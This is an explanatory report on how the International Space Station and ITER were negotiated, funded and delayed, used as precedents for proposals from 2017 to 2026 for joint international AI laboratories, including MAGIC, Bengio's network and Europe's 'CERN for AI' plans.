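In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed space station within ten years and invited allied countries to take part. Canada, Japan and several European states signed an agreement with the United States in September 1988. By 1993 NASA had spent billions of dollars on successive designs without launching any part of the station. That June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the project.

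Russia had a working station, Mir, and long experience of keeping crews in orbit, but very little money. In September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian Prime Minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to combine the two countries' plans. In December the other partners joined in formally inviting Russia to take part.

American officials feared that Russian rocket engineers, many of whom had gone unpaid since the Soviet Union collapsed, would sell their skills to countries such as Iran and North Korea. NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million for visits to Mir and related work. Russia agreed to follow international guidelines on missile exports and not to provide India with the technology for making a powerful rocket engine. NASA also expected Russian equipment to save about $2 billion, and the project's new role in foreign policy helped it survive in Congress.

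Work on the station kept major Russian space companies in business, but some Russian institutes still helped Iran's missile programme in the late 1990s. In 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station, then relaxed the rule in 2005 because NASA needed seats on Russian spacecraft. Nobody knows how many engineers would have gone abroad without the project. The expected savings also shrank. Zvezda, the module with the first living quarters, reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late, after Russia's government did not pay its builder on time. NASA had meanwhile spent money on a backup.

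### Separate jurisdictions on one station

Fifteen governments signed the current space station agreement in Washington on 29 January 1998. Eleven of them are European states that act as one partner through the European Space Agency (ESA), so the station has five partners. The agreement's English text appears in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998).

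The agreement did not create an organisation with its own staff and budget, so the station is a partnership and not, strictly speaking, a special-purpose intergovernmental body. NASA leads the overall management and has a separate memorandum with each of the other four agencies, such as the *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) with ESA. The partners try to decide by consensus.

*Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) describes a dilemma over whether to treat the station as a single object. The partners decided not to. Each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them, and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. Patent law treats an invention made in the Japanese laboratory as made in Japan. A state may prosecute its own astronaut for a crime committed in another partner's module. The partners also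 waive most claims against each other for damage.

These rules let rivals connect their equipment without agreeing on a common owner or body of law. Partners must share the information needed to connect modules and operate them safely, but they can restrict its further use, and the agreement does not oblige them to break their own export laws.

### Barter

Each partner pays for its own modules. Under the 1998 agreement, partners should try to keep payments between them to a minimum, using barter where they agree to it. The 1988 memorandum already allowed for "barter, purchase, or other arrangements" to obtain more use of the station, according to a later arrangement between NASA and ESA.

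Europe built two connecting modules for NASA in return for the launch of its Columbus laboratory on the Space Shuttle. It covered its share of the station's common running costs by sending five cargo ships between 2008 and 2014. Later it supplied the module that provides power and propulsion for NASA's Orion spacecraft. Canada provided the station's robotic arm and received 2.3 per cent of the research use outside the Russian modules. Russia keeps the use of its own modules.

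Barter lets a government spend its contribution at home, which makes the spending easier to defend in parliament. But partners have to agree on how many cargo flights a laboratory launch is worth, and a partner that relies on another's service may have no alternative. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, only Russia's Soyuz could carry crews to the station. NASA paid cash for seats until SpaceX began flying astronauts in 2020, and the price reached about $90 million per seat.

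### The station since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine, neither Russia nor the United States could easily run its part of the station alone. The station relied mainly on Russian engines and cargo ships to maintain its altitude, while the Russian modules got much of their electricity from American solar panels. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, suggested that without Russia the station might fall on the United States or Europe.

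In July 2022 his successor, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Robyn Gatens, who ran the station for NASA, replied that the agency had received no formal notice, according to *International Space Station programme* (2022). That same month the two agencies agreed to exchange seats without payment, so that an American would fly on each Soyuz and a Russian on some American spacecraft. This ensured that both sides would have someone on board to operate their modules if either side's spacecraft stopped flying.

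Mutual dependence does not fully explain why the space station partnership survived. ESA ended its joint Mars rover mission with Russia in 2022, even though the rover needed a Russian landing platform. Europe could postpone the rover for years, but the station had a crew on board and needed engine burns every month.

Russia has since committed to the station until at least 2028, and the other partners until 2030, according to *Politics of the International Space Station*. NASA plans to bring the station down in 2031 if commercial stations can meet the agency's needs by then. In 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will push the station into the atmosphere over a remote part of the ocean. If Russia left in 2028, the other partners would have to replace its services for the last two years.

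### From the Geneva summit to the ITER Agreement

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped steel vessel in which magnets hold extremely hot gas away from the walls. Its main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), it will be nearly ten times as large as any existing tokamak.

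Soviet and Western scientists had been sharing fusion results since the late 1950s. INTOR, a joint project that preceded ITER, brought national teams to Vienna two to four times a year but never reached the design stage. Participants recalled that "things started cycling" (ITER, 2025). In November 1985 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva and called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion. This call was the last item in their joint statement, and it gave them something to agree on while they argued about nuclear weapons.

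Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States then worked on a design for ITER. The United States left in the late 1990s, and the others designed a smaller machine at about half the cost. Canada, Europe, Japan and Russia began negotiating its construction in November 2001. The United States returned and China joined in February 2003, and South Korea joined in June. Canada withdrew that December, and India joined two years later.

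The hardest dispute was over the site. By December 2003 the talks had stalled between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) lists what Europe gave Japan in June 2005 for accepting the French site:

- support for a Japanese candidate as Director-General
- manufacturing work worth about a tenth of ITER's construction cost
- a larger share of the staff than Japan's contribution would justify
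- 339 million euros for related research in Japan, which Japan matched

The seven ITER members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, twenty-one years after the Geneva summit, and it took effect in October 2007. Unlike the space station agreement, it created an international organisation with its own staff and budget.

### Who pays, and with what

Europe pays almost half of the construction cost because it is the host, and a smaller share of the later costs.

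| Member | Share of construction (per cent) | Value in 1989 dollars (millions) | Share of operation (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.46 | 1,626 | 34 |
| Japan and the United States, each | 9.09 | 325 | 13 |
| China, India, Russia and South Korea, each | 9.09 | 325 | 10 |

During construction, Europe has three votes in ITER's Council and each other member has one. When members cannot reach consensus, most decisions need six of the nine votes, so the other six members can outvote Europe if they all agree. But any member can block the choice of Director-General or a change to the total budget or cost shares.

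ITER's negotiators expected more than 80 per cent of the construction contributions to come in kind, mostly as components. They assigned every component a value in an accounting unit based on 1989 dollars. A member receives credit for that value when it delivers the component, even if the component cost much more to make. Each member therefore bears the risk of high costs in its own factories, and no government has to send a large sum to France.

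Members wanted to make components as much for the knowledge as for accounting reasons. A country that only sent money would get the results of the experiments, but its companies might not learn how to build a fusion reactor. The negotiators therefore split many jobs among several members. For example, six members made the superconducting cable for the largest set of magnets, although fewer factories could have done it.

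Russia has gained industrial capacity and experience from ITER. Юрьева reports in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%* that Alexei Likhachev, head of the state nuclear company Rosatom, said work for ITER had revived the country's superconductor industry. Rosatom is also designing its own tokamak. Unlike Eurochemic, ITER does not sell anything, so its members can build reactors at home without competing with it for customers.

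### How the division of work slowed ITER

The reactor's core consists of nine sector modules, each weighing about 1,100 tonnes. Each module combines a section of the steel vessel, a thermal shield and two magnets. South Korea made the shields and four of the vessel sections, and Europe made the other five sections. Europe and Japan wound the magnets, using cable from six members and structures made mainly in Japan.

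This arrangement could turn a problem in one factory into a delay for the whole project:

1. The negotiators divided the machine into about ninety packages and assigned them to members in 2006, before ITER's new staff had reviewed the design.
2. Each member set up a domestic agency, which chooses the manufacturers, signs their contracts and pays them. ITER specifies the parts and checks the work, but it usually cannot replace a slow manufacturer or pay it to hurry.
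3. When ITER changes the design, it has to settle the effects on cost and schedule with every agency involved.
4. Some faults appear only when the parts reach France and workers try to join them.
5. Workers cannot complete a module until all its parts are ready, so one late or faulty part holds up those that arrived on time.
6. ITER still has to pay its staff and site contractors during the delay. If this takes the project over its total budget, all seven members must approve the increase.

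ITER has had serious trouble with the fit and quality of its parts. Workers spent three years correcting the edges of vessel sections so they could weld them together, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Tests in late 2021 also found leaks in the thermal shield. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports that cooling pipes had cracked because of stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left over from silver plating. ITER decided to replace the pipes and had to lift out a module it had already installed.

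Payment in kind cannot explain all of this. The shields came from a single country, and an ordinary contractor might have made the same mistake. ITER also blames the Covid-19 pandemic, the difficulty of making components for the first time, and overly optimistic plans. Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, adds late deliveries and problems with the regulator. But ITER did not hold most of the contracts, so it had fewer ways to recover from these setbacks.

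ITER has recently done better under the same division of work. It reorganised its management and adopted a new plan in 2024. In November 2025 it reported that two years of work had run slightly ahead of schedule and below the expected cost, measured against the new plan, which already allowed for the earlier delays. Workers installed the sixth module in July 2026, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Europe delivered its last vessel section that October, and ITER expects to install the final module in mid-2027.

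### Dates and budgets

The 2006 documents allowed ten years for construction. ITER's later plans are easier to compare by milestone:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief low-energy test | 2034, with a more complete machine |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| First operation with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's widely reported nine-year delay, from 2025 to 2034, is the gap between the earlier date for a short test and the new date for the start of real research. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen ITER needs to reach its power goal, is delayed by four years. Sözcü puts the total delay to the first experiments at about eighteen years relative to the original schedule.

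The 2006 documents valued ITER's construction at 3,578 million dollars in 1989 prices, or roughly 9 billion in 2024 prices, with a possible increase of 10 per cent. In 2024, Gizmodo, citing *Scientific American*, put the cost at more than 22 billion dollars, four times the initial estimates. Adjusted for inflation, the cost is closer to two and a half times the 2006 figure. *ITER's new project baseline*, published by the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM, reported that the 2024 plan added about 5 billion euros, a figure then still under review.

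Nobody can state ITER's total cost precisely, because its accounts record the agreed value of each component, while the real cost is spread across seven members' budgets, with different wages and currencies. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total at 65 billion dollars, about three times ITER's own figure.

The delays also mean that the founding agreement no longer fits ITER's schedule. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) lasts 35 years, matching the original plan of ten years for construction, twenty for experiments and five for shutting down. It expires in October 2042, so the shutdown should begin in 2037, two years before ITER now expects to use its full fuel. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by October 2036.

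### Commitment against control

Payment in kind helps to keep governments in a project because it creates factories, jobs and specialists at home that would lose their purpose if the country left. ITER's rules also discourage withdrawal. Any member except Europe has been able to give notice of withdrawal since 2017, but it would still owe its full share of construction. The agreement also has no procedure for expelling a member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes fusion as an exception to Europe's wider break with Russia.

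In November 2026 a Rosatom institute agreed to send engineers to France to prepare the electrical equipment it had built for ITER's magnets. The institute blamed sanctions for the long and difficult negotiations, according to the trade site RusCable. The first group should arrive in early 2027, and the work should finish in 2031. ITER needs people who understand the equipment, and Russia wants the experience for its own fusion projects.

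The same arrangement weakens central control of the schedule. NASA could not make the Russian government pay for Zvezda, and ITER could not simply order a late component from another supplier. ITER's staff have more authority than ELDO's had over the Europa rocket, including final responsibility for quality, but members still hold most of the contracts. ESA's geographic return rule partly avoids this problem, because ESA or its main contractor remains the customer.

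ITER's delays support the argument that a treaty body would be too slow for AI, although a computing centre would not need a unique part from every member to start. A more serious problem for an AI body may be that ITER's approach spreads the skills to build the machine. ITER's members want to share these skills because fusion does not use the materials of an atomic bomb and the agreement limits the shared technology to peaceful purposes. If the technology were dangerous, teaching every member to build it would let each of them continue developing it alone.

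## The first proposals for joint AI development, 2017 to 2024

The first proposals for a joint AI laboratory used CERN as their model. The shared institute was meant to help universities and smaller countries catch up with a few rich companies. In 2023, after companies had released much more capable systems, new proposals presented a joint laboratory as a way to keep dangerous AI under control. Governments have not built any of the laboratories proposed in these early papers.

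### Laboratories for catching up, 2017 to 2022

Gary Marcus, an American psychologist who had recently sold an AI start-up to Uber, made an early case for joint AI development in the New York Times in July 2017. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Stuck. Here’s How to Move It Forward*, he wrote that AI systems could tell dog breeds apart but could not read as reliably as an eleven-year-old. To really read, a machine would have to parse sentences, connect them with knowledge about the world and infer what the writer had left out. He thought each of these problems could occupy a university laboratory for a lifetime.

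Marcus proposed an international project to teach machines to read, and hoped it would make AI a public good. Companies had enough money for such work, but he expected the pressure of quarterly results to keep them on narrow tasks such as placing advertisements. OpenAI, one of the largest laboratories that promised open research, had about 50 staff, according to the version of the article that Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted. Marcus envied CERN its thousands of scientists and billions of dollars.

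Companies soon undermined his premise by doing more for machine reading than he had expected. Researchers at Google had published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in June 2017. Companies then spent heavily on training larger and larger versions, which can now read a long document and answer questions about it, though Marcus denies that they understand what they read. No government took up his project, but he was still discussing CERN in a November 2021 interview, Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021).

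Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger, security researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, were more concerned about rivalry between states. They observed that governments had begun to treat AI as a strategic resource and to shield their own companies and researchers from foreign influence (Fischer and Wenger, 2019). A government that expects the first mover to win may rush immature systems into use and cause accidents. Countries without large AI companies would also come to depend on foreign firms and on other governments' decisions. In a shorter version, published in Diplomatic Courier as *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, they added that companies faced a similar conflict between releasing products quickly and making them safe.

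Fischer and Wenger proposed a politically neutral research hub and considered Switzerland a suitable host. The hub would do basic research, including on alternatives to the deep-learning methods that companies favoured. It would also study AI's technical and social risks, advise on international norms and train students. Any state could join, but they expected a small coalition to start the hub. They wanted its members to come from several regions, so that other countries would not see it as one region's attempt to get ahead. Members would contribute according to their means, partly in kind if they wished, and share the results. Like the IAEA, the hub could be independent but report to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

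This plan would have done more to help small countries than to slow the race. The United States and China could have used the hub's findings and still continued their own programmes. Fischer and Wenger hoped that scientists who worked together would build trust between their countries, as they had at CERN. But CERN's members were not competing to sell or weaponise what they discovered there.

Switzerland has since offered itself as a neutral host for several smaller efforts, none of which is the treaty laboratory that Fischer and Wenger had in mind. The founder of Lab42, a private laboratory in Davos, also presented Swiss neutrality as an advantage, Swissinfo reported. In January 2024 the Swiss foreign ministry and several research institutions launched a network that aims to give researchers in poorer countries access to supercomputers. The government's *How Switzerland became a global hub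 for artificial intelligence* (About Switzerland, 2026) credits the country's universities, its supercomputers and the international organisations in Geneva.

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) for the United States and its partners, but not their rivals. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022), written at Stanford University, set out a blueprint for the institute. The institute was meant to address two problems. First, researchers in democracies struggled to work together, partly because dozens of American agencies funded research and foreign partners did not know which to approach. Second, authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and censorship and might shape international standards. The institute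 would aim to show that AI designed to respect privacy could be just as powerful and profitable as other AI.

Zhang and colleagues envisaged a project smaller than CERN. They wanted an institute that could open quickly, so they proposed housing it at an existing American university. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, would fund and oversee it without owning it. The agency had already set up eighteen national AI institutes this way, and most were soon running, but each received at most $4 million a year. Stanford's particle accelerator laboratory had a federal contract worth $1.73 billion over five years, but that contract used a legal form that takes much longer to arrange. Zhang and colleagues suggested that MAIRI, once established, might move to that form. Most of its work would be unclassified, so that foreign researchers could take part without American security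 clearance.

Ho and colleagues still described MAIRI as exploratory in July 2023, and it does not appear to have opened since. By then, frontier AI had become so expensive that the planned budget of a few million dollars a year could pay for useful research and conferences but not for training a leading model.

### The change of purpose in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks public figures were proposing international bodies to contain AI. In April the British investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the Financial Times that governments should slow the race towards what he called "God-like AI". He imagined an "Island", a secure facility cut off from outside networks, which would be the only lawful place to try to build such a system. In May three leaders of OpenAI proposed an international agency like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. Samuel Hammond, an American economist, called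 for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

Marcus's proposals changed in the same way. In 2017 he wanted a body like CERN because AI was not capable enough. In April 2023 he and the researcher Anka Reuel called for an international AI agency, and in May he told a US Senate committee that the world might eventually need a body like CERN to work on AI safety.

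An institute for catching up can publish everything, welcome new members and leave companies alone, but a laboratory meant to contain danger may have to keep its methods secret, exclude some countries and stop other people from doing the same work. Many experts doubted that such a drastic remedy was necessary. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks.

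### Four models for an international body

Ho and colleagues sorted the possible tasks of an international body into four models. The first two in the table would assess or regulate AI that others build, and the other two would do technical work themselves.

| Model | Task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | UN climate panel (IPCC) | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
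| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | IAEA, civil aviation agency (ICAO) | Slow procedures; states reluctant to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire frontier AI and give members access | Vaccine alliance (Gavi), IAEA fuel bank | Dangerous uses could spread; access may not be enough |
| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse | CERN, ITER | Needs companies' models; may draw away their safety staff |

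A climate panel has much more research to work with than an AI commission would. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023, and experts disagreed even about which risks were real.

Of the four, the Frontier AI Collaborative was the one that would develop AI jointly. Ho and colleagues pictured it as a partnership with companies. It could pay them for access to their models or fund new models for neglected uses. Members might receive this technology in return for accepting stricter rules, for example on military AI. The Collaborative could also use its systems for defence, by repairing security flaws in power grids or helping experts study threats before they spread.

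The Collaborative's defensive role makes the problem of misuse worse. A system good enough to find security flaws in a power grid can also help an attacker exploit them. Ho and colleagues therefore expected the systems best able to protect people to pose an exceptional risk of misuse. Even a user without the weights might imitate a model by collecting its answers. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting the movement of weights, excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, and requiring members to join a wider system of regulation. These precautions are sensible, but they would shrink the broad coalition that was supposed to make the Collaborative legitimate. The paper concluded that it was unclear whether the Collaborative could develop systems powerful enough to be useful and still share them safely.

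The AI Safety Project would have had large computers and leading researchers but would have depended on companies for the models it studied. A company might refuse access because visiting researchers could copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model. Ho and colleagues pointed out that the access researchers need depends on the research. They can test a model for dangerous abilities remotely, but they need the weights to study its internal workings. An older, less sensitive model may be enough for that.

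Ho and colleagues also feared that the Project might hire safety researchers away from the companies where they were most useful. Someone who works beside the engineers may understand a new system better and can object before its release. Joint appointments would reduce this loss. In the 1950s, by contrast, physicists had good reason to move to CERN because it was going to have Europe's best machine. Ho and colleagues did not claim that any of their four models was the best.

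### MAGIC, a laboratory with a monopoly

In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one international facility develop all advanced AI, with a worldwide ban on anyone else doing so. Andrea Miotti worked at the time for Conjecture, a London AI company whose research approach is among those the paper mentions as potentially safer. The plan resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would also have given the dangerous work to a single international owner.

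Some proposals for governing AI at the time relied on auditing models after developers had trained them. Hausenloy and colleagues thought that this would be too late:

1. Nobody fully understands how today's large models work, so developers cannot predict everything a new one will be able to do.
2. A model's abilities may grow quickly during training, so it could become dangerous before anyone tests the finished system.
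3. Overseers must therefore watch training continuously and be able to stop it.
4. Such close oversight requires a single facility, with a ban on advanced development everywhere else.

Their evidence supports the first step better than the second. They quote the head of the AI company Anthropic as saying that some abilities emerge only after a million people have used a model. That shows that tests miss some abilities, but not that a model can do harm while still in training. The last step is also open to question, because inspectors could watch training at several laboratories. The case for a single laboratory also depends on the claim that competing laboratories would not stop when they should.

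MAGIC would have four features.

MAGIC would be exclusive, meaning that no one else could train a model with more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twenty times as much, so the limit would have prevented companies from training another model like it. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

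MAGIC would focus on safety. It would first try to match the abilities of existing models using designs whose limits people could understand and prove, rather than simply build larger models. It would add new abilities only after that, and slowly. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

To keep the work secure, the facility would have no internet connection. Staff would undergo background checks and continued monitoring of their private lives, know only their own part of the work, and face prison for revealing secrets. They could not take similar jobs after leaving. The paper mentions Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

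**Collective.** All member states would share the benefits. The first would probably be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which cost little to share. If general-purpose systems later proved safe, members would also share the income from them.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in each of the four. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less compute, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering its limit. There was little evidence that the safer designs would work. A single secretive laboratory might make slower progress than many open ones. Sharing the work with scientists from every member state would make secrets harder to keep, so Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that many countries join the ban but few take part in the most advanced research.

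The MAGIC proposal's historical examples are weaker than its argument needs. It cites the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret, although Soviet spies stole secrets from the project. It also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries gave up chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers could supply substitutes for those chemicals, but MAGIC would have to invent a safe substitute for today's AI models.

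### The moratorium and the missing politics

MAGIC could not work without the ban, which is called a moratorium in the paper. At first, governments would require cloud-computing companies to block any training run above the limit. Because these companies already measure what their customers use, the paper described new domestic monitoring as unnecessary, although member states would have to verify one another's enforcement. There were few developers to watch. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI chips, estimated that perhaps thirty organisations in the world could assemble enough compute to train a leading model.

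As chips became cheaper and more widely available, members would have to monitor the hardware itself. They would keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export the chips, their designs or chipmaking equipment to non-members and states that broke the rules. Better algorithms would be harder to control because governments cannot stop ideas from crossing borders.

Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether the MAGIC plan was politically feasible or what laws it would need. The plan also omits most of what a founding agreement must settle, including voting rules, a budget and terms of withdrawal, and it assigns no one to decide whether a proof of safety is good enough. They suggest only a starting point, in which the United States and a few other countries with most of the leading developers could impose moratoria at home and then turn them into a treaty. The United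 States would restrain its own companies first and hope that its rivals followed, whereas in 1946 it proposed to keep its bombs until international control was working.

The following month, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) set out the ban on its own, with no exemption for MAGIC. The draft treaty also provided for emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and talks on an international agency to enforce the limit.

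### Does the exemption defeat the ban?

Some supporters of a ban think that leaving out the exemption was right. They argue that the case for a ban rules out MAGIC as well:

1. The reason for a limit is that nobody knows how to build AI above it safely.
2. An international laboratory does not know either. Guards and locked doors keep thieves out, but they do not make a system behave as its builders intend.
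3. If training above the limit is dangerous, MAGIC should not do it. If it is safe, other countries will want to do it too.
4. Therefore an exemption is either too dangerous or unnecessary.

They add that a government might accept that a technology is too dangerous for anyone to build, but will find it harder to accept that a laboratory it does not control is allowed to do so.

The best reply is that MAGIC's research would be restricted. It would begin with abilities that existing models already have, look for safer ways to produce them, and stop if it failed. It would not be allowed to train the largest model its resources allowed. The post *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* compares this with research on lethal pathogens, which governments either forbid or confine to laboratories with very strict precautions. The limit on compute is also only a rough measure of danger.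 Some training above it may be safe for a careful team with no competitors but reckless for a company that has to release a product before its rivals.

This reply answers the claim that the builder makes no difference, because a laboratory without competitors can wait. But it works only if someone outside MAGIC can judge the proof of safety and enforce a stop, because the staff would have an interest in continuing, and so would governments waiting for cures or income. The comparison with pathogens is also limited, since biologists usually know roughly what a virus can do before they handle it, while the argument for MAGIC is that nobody knows this about a new AI model. Even strict laboratories have accidents. In 1978, smallpox killed a woman who worked in a British medical school where researchers were studying the virus.

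If MAGIC never moved beyond existing abilities without a proof, it would spend years as a safety laboratory operating during a ban. The objection is much weaker against that version, but governments would gain less from it, and the promised benefits of more powerful AI might never arrive.

Governments did not adopt MAGIC, but writers on treaties continued to cite it, for example in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Some later proposals for a ban focused on inspection. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research.

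### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped to create deep learning, suggested a different structure in 2023, with several non-profit laboratories cooperating under the oversight of more than one country. They would study how to make AI safe and how to defend people against dangerous systems. Bengio feared relying on a single laboratory, because no other could respond if a government seized it or its leaders made a serious mistake.

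Hausenloy and colleagues cited Bengio when they considered replacing their proposed single facility with a network of fewer than ten, each free to choose its own scientific direction. They accepted that varied approaches would probably speed up safety research, but warned that a network would be harder to secure and control.

Whether one laboratory or several would be safer depends on the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that each laboratory independently has a one in ten chance of having its model weights stolen. With five laboratories, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and if they all hold the same model, one theft is enough to expose it. Now suppose that each independently has a one in ten chance of falling under the control of someone who would abuse it. The chance that all five would is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so at least one honest laboratory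 would almost certainly remain.

In practice the chances would not be independent. Laboratories that used the same software could all have the same security flaw, and a war could lead several governments to seize laboratories at once. An honest laboratory could also do little to counter a misused one unless its own systems were about as capable. Bengio's network therefore protects best against political capture and scientific error, while MAGIC's single site protects best against theft. Urenco's experience also suggests that spreading work across sites makes theft easier, since Khan gained access to German designs through a Dutch firm.

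States did not create the network Bengio proposed. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a donor-funded safety laboratory in Montreal. It is a non-profit, as he had recommended, but it is a single laboratory and governments do not run it.

### Megaprojects as a use of compute

In a February 2024 paper on computing power, Sastry, Heim and colleagues discussed a joint laboratory as one way for governments to decide who gets compute and for what. Governments could also direct compute towards beneficial projects, spread it more evenly among countries, or use it to speed up or slow down AI as a whole. The nineteen authors included Bengio, Robert Trager, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all of whom had worked with Ho.

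Of the joint megaprojects they list, the computing centre for outside researchers is closest to what Marcus and the Swiss researchers had wanted, because scientists from many countries would share its equipment. A safety laboratory would have to train its own models or get access to companies' models, which Ho and colleagues had described as difficult.

The frontier developer is closest to MAGIC, but Sastry and colleagues did not propose a monopoly. They warned that badly designed controls on compute could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. The risk of concentrating power would be especially high with a joint developer, because whoever controlled its computers would control much of the world's most capable AI.

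Governments did not start a worldwide megaproject. European researchers had been campaigning for their own laboratory since 2018, and American companies continued to build the largest training clusters for themselves. In March 2024, Klein and Patrick predicted in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that several overlapping institutions would govern AI instead of a single one.

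Events have so far gone largely as Ho and colleagues expected. An international group of experts led by Bengio published a report on AI safety in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that August, so two bodies are now working on the task that Ho and colleagues proposed for a commission. They also thought that the taskforce Britain set up in 2023, with Hogarth as its chair, might grow into a multilateral safety project, but it became a national institute that tests companies' models. The joint developer, which would have cost the most and required the most trust, remained a proposal.

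## Europe's "CERN for AI", 2018 to December 2026

In June 2018 several hundred European researchers called for a joint AI laboratory as well known as CERN. Politicians later compared other plans to CERN, including a research scheme and a group of large data centres. Seven governments finally launched a joint laboratory in December 2026, with a different purpose and far less money than the most detailed earlier design had proposed.

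### CLAIRE and the promise of 2024

The researchers called their network CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. It is now called CAIRNE. Its founders, Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek, worried that Europe was falling behind the United States and China and losing its best researchers. They proposed to link existing laboratories and add a central campus with computers on the scale of Google's, where scientists from across Europe could work together for a time.

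Specialists in machine learning started a similar campaign the same year. Their organisation, ELLIS, also asked for a joint institute at first, but it grew mainly as a network of research units at existing universities and institutes. The EU also preferred networks. In 2020 it awarded about 50 million euros to several groups of AI research centres. The money paid for cooperation but not for a campus or a large machine.

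The campaign gained an economic argument after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argued that market forces alone were unlikely to produce a fully European language model. Mistral, the French company that seemed most likely to build one, had just raised 600 million euros, largely from North American companies.

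CLAIRE's "AI moonshot" was one of several competing plans at the time. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists it alongside a "CERN for AI in Science", which the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024. The advisers wanted to help chemists, biologists and other scientists use AI, whereas CLAIRE mainly wanted to improve AI itself.

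In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term as Commission President, promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN. Her promise did not settle what Europe would build, since a research council usually awards grants to other institutions, while CERN runs its own laboratory.

### A laboratory for 30 billion euros

The Centre for Future Generations, another Brussels think tank, produced a much more specific plan. Its report *CERN for AI: The EU's Seat at the Table* (September 2024) argued for a laboratory, and *Building CERN for AI* (early 2025) described how it would work.

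The laboratory's mission would be to develop general-purpose AI that people could trust. In a later article, *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations explained that this required systems to be technically robust and remain under human control, and users to be able to understand why a system behaves as it does. Commercial laboratories have less reason to try unfamiliar designs because they are under pressure to release products before their competitors.

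The article also argued that reliance on American or Chinese providers exposes Europe to data theft, restrictions on service and bad terms of trade. A government can reduce the first two risks without a European laboratory by running a foreign model with published weights on its own computers. But it would still depend on the developer for the next model, and it could not easily check how the developer had trained the current one.

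The think tank proposed a budget of 30 to 35 billion euros over the first three years, mainly for computing. That is 10 to 12 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN spends. The think tank wanted this much because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers would have to test their ideas at close to the scale the leading companies use.

Nobody knew which methods would work, so the plan borrowed from ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives programme managers unusual freedom to choose risky projects and to stop them. Applied to AI, the approach works roughly as follows:

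1. Programme managers fund several competing ideas for making AI more reliable.
2. Each team tests its idea on small models.
3. The managers end the projects that fail and move their money and computing time to the most promising ones.
4. The laboratory trains large models with the methods that survive.

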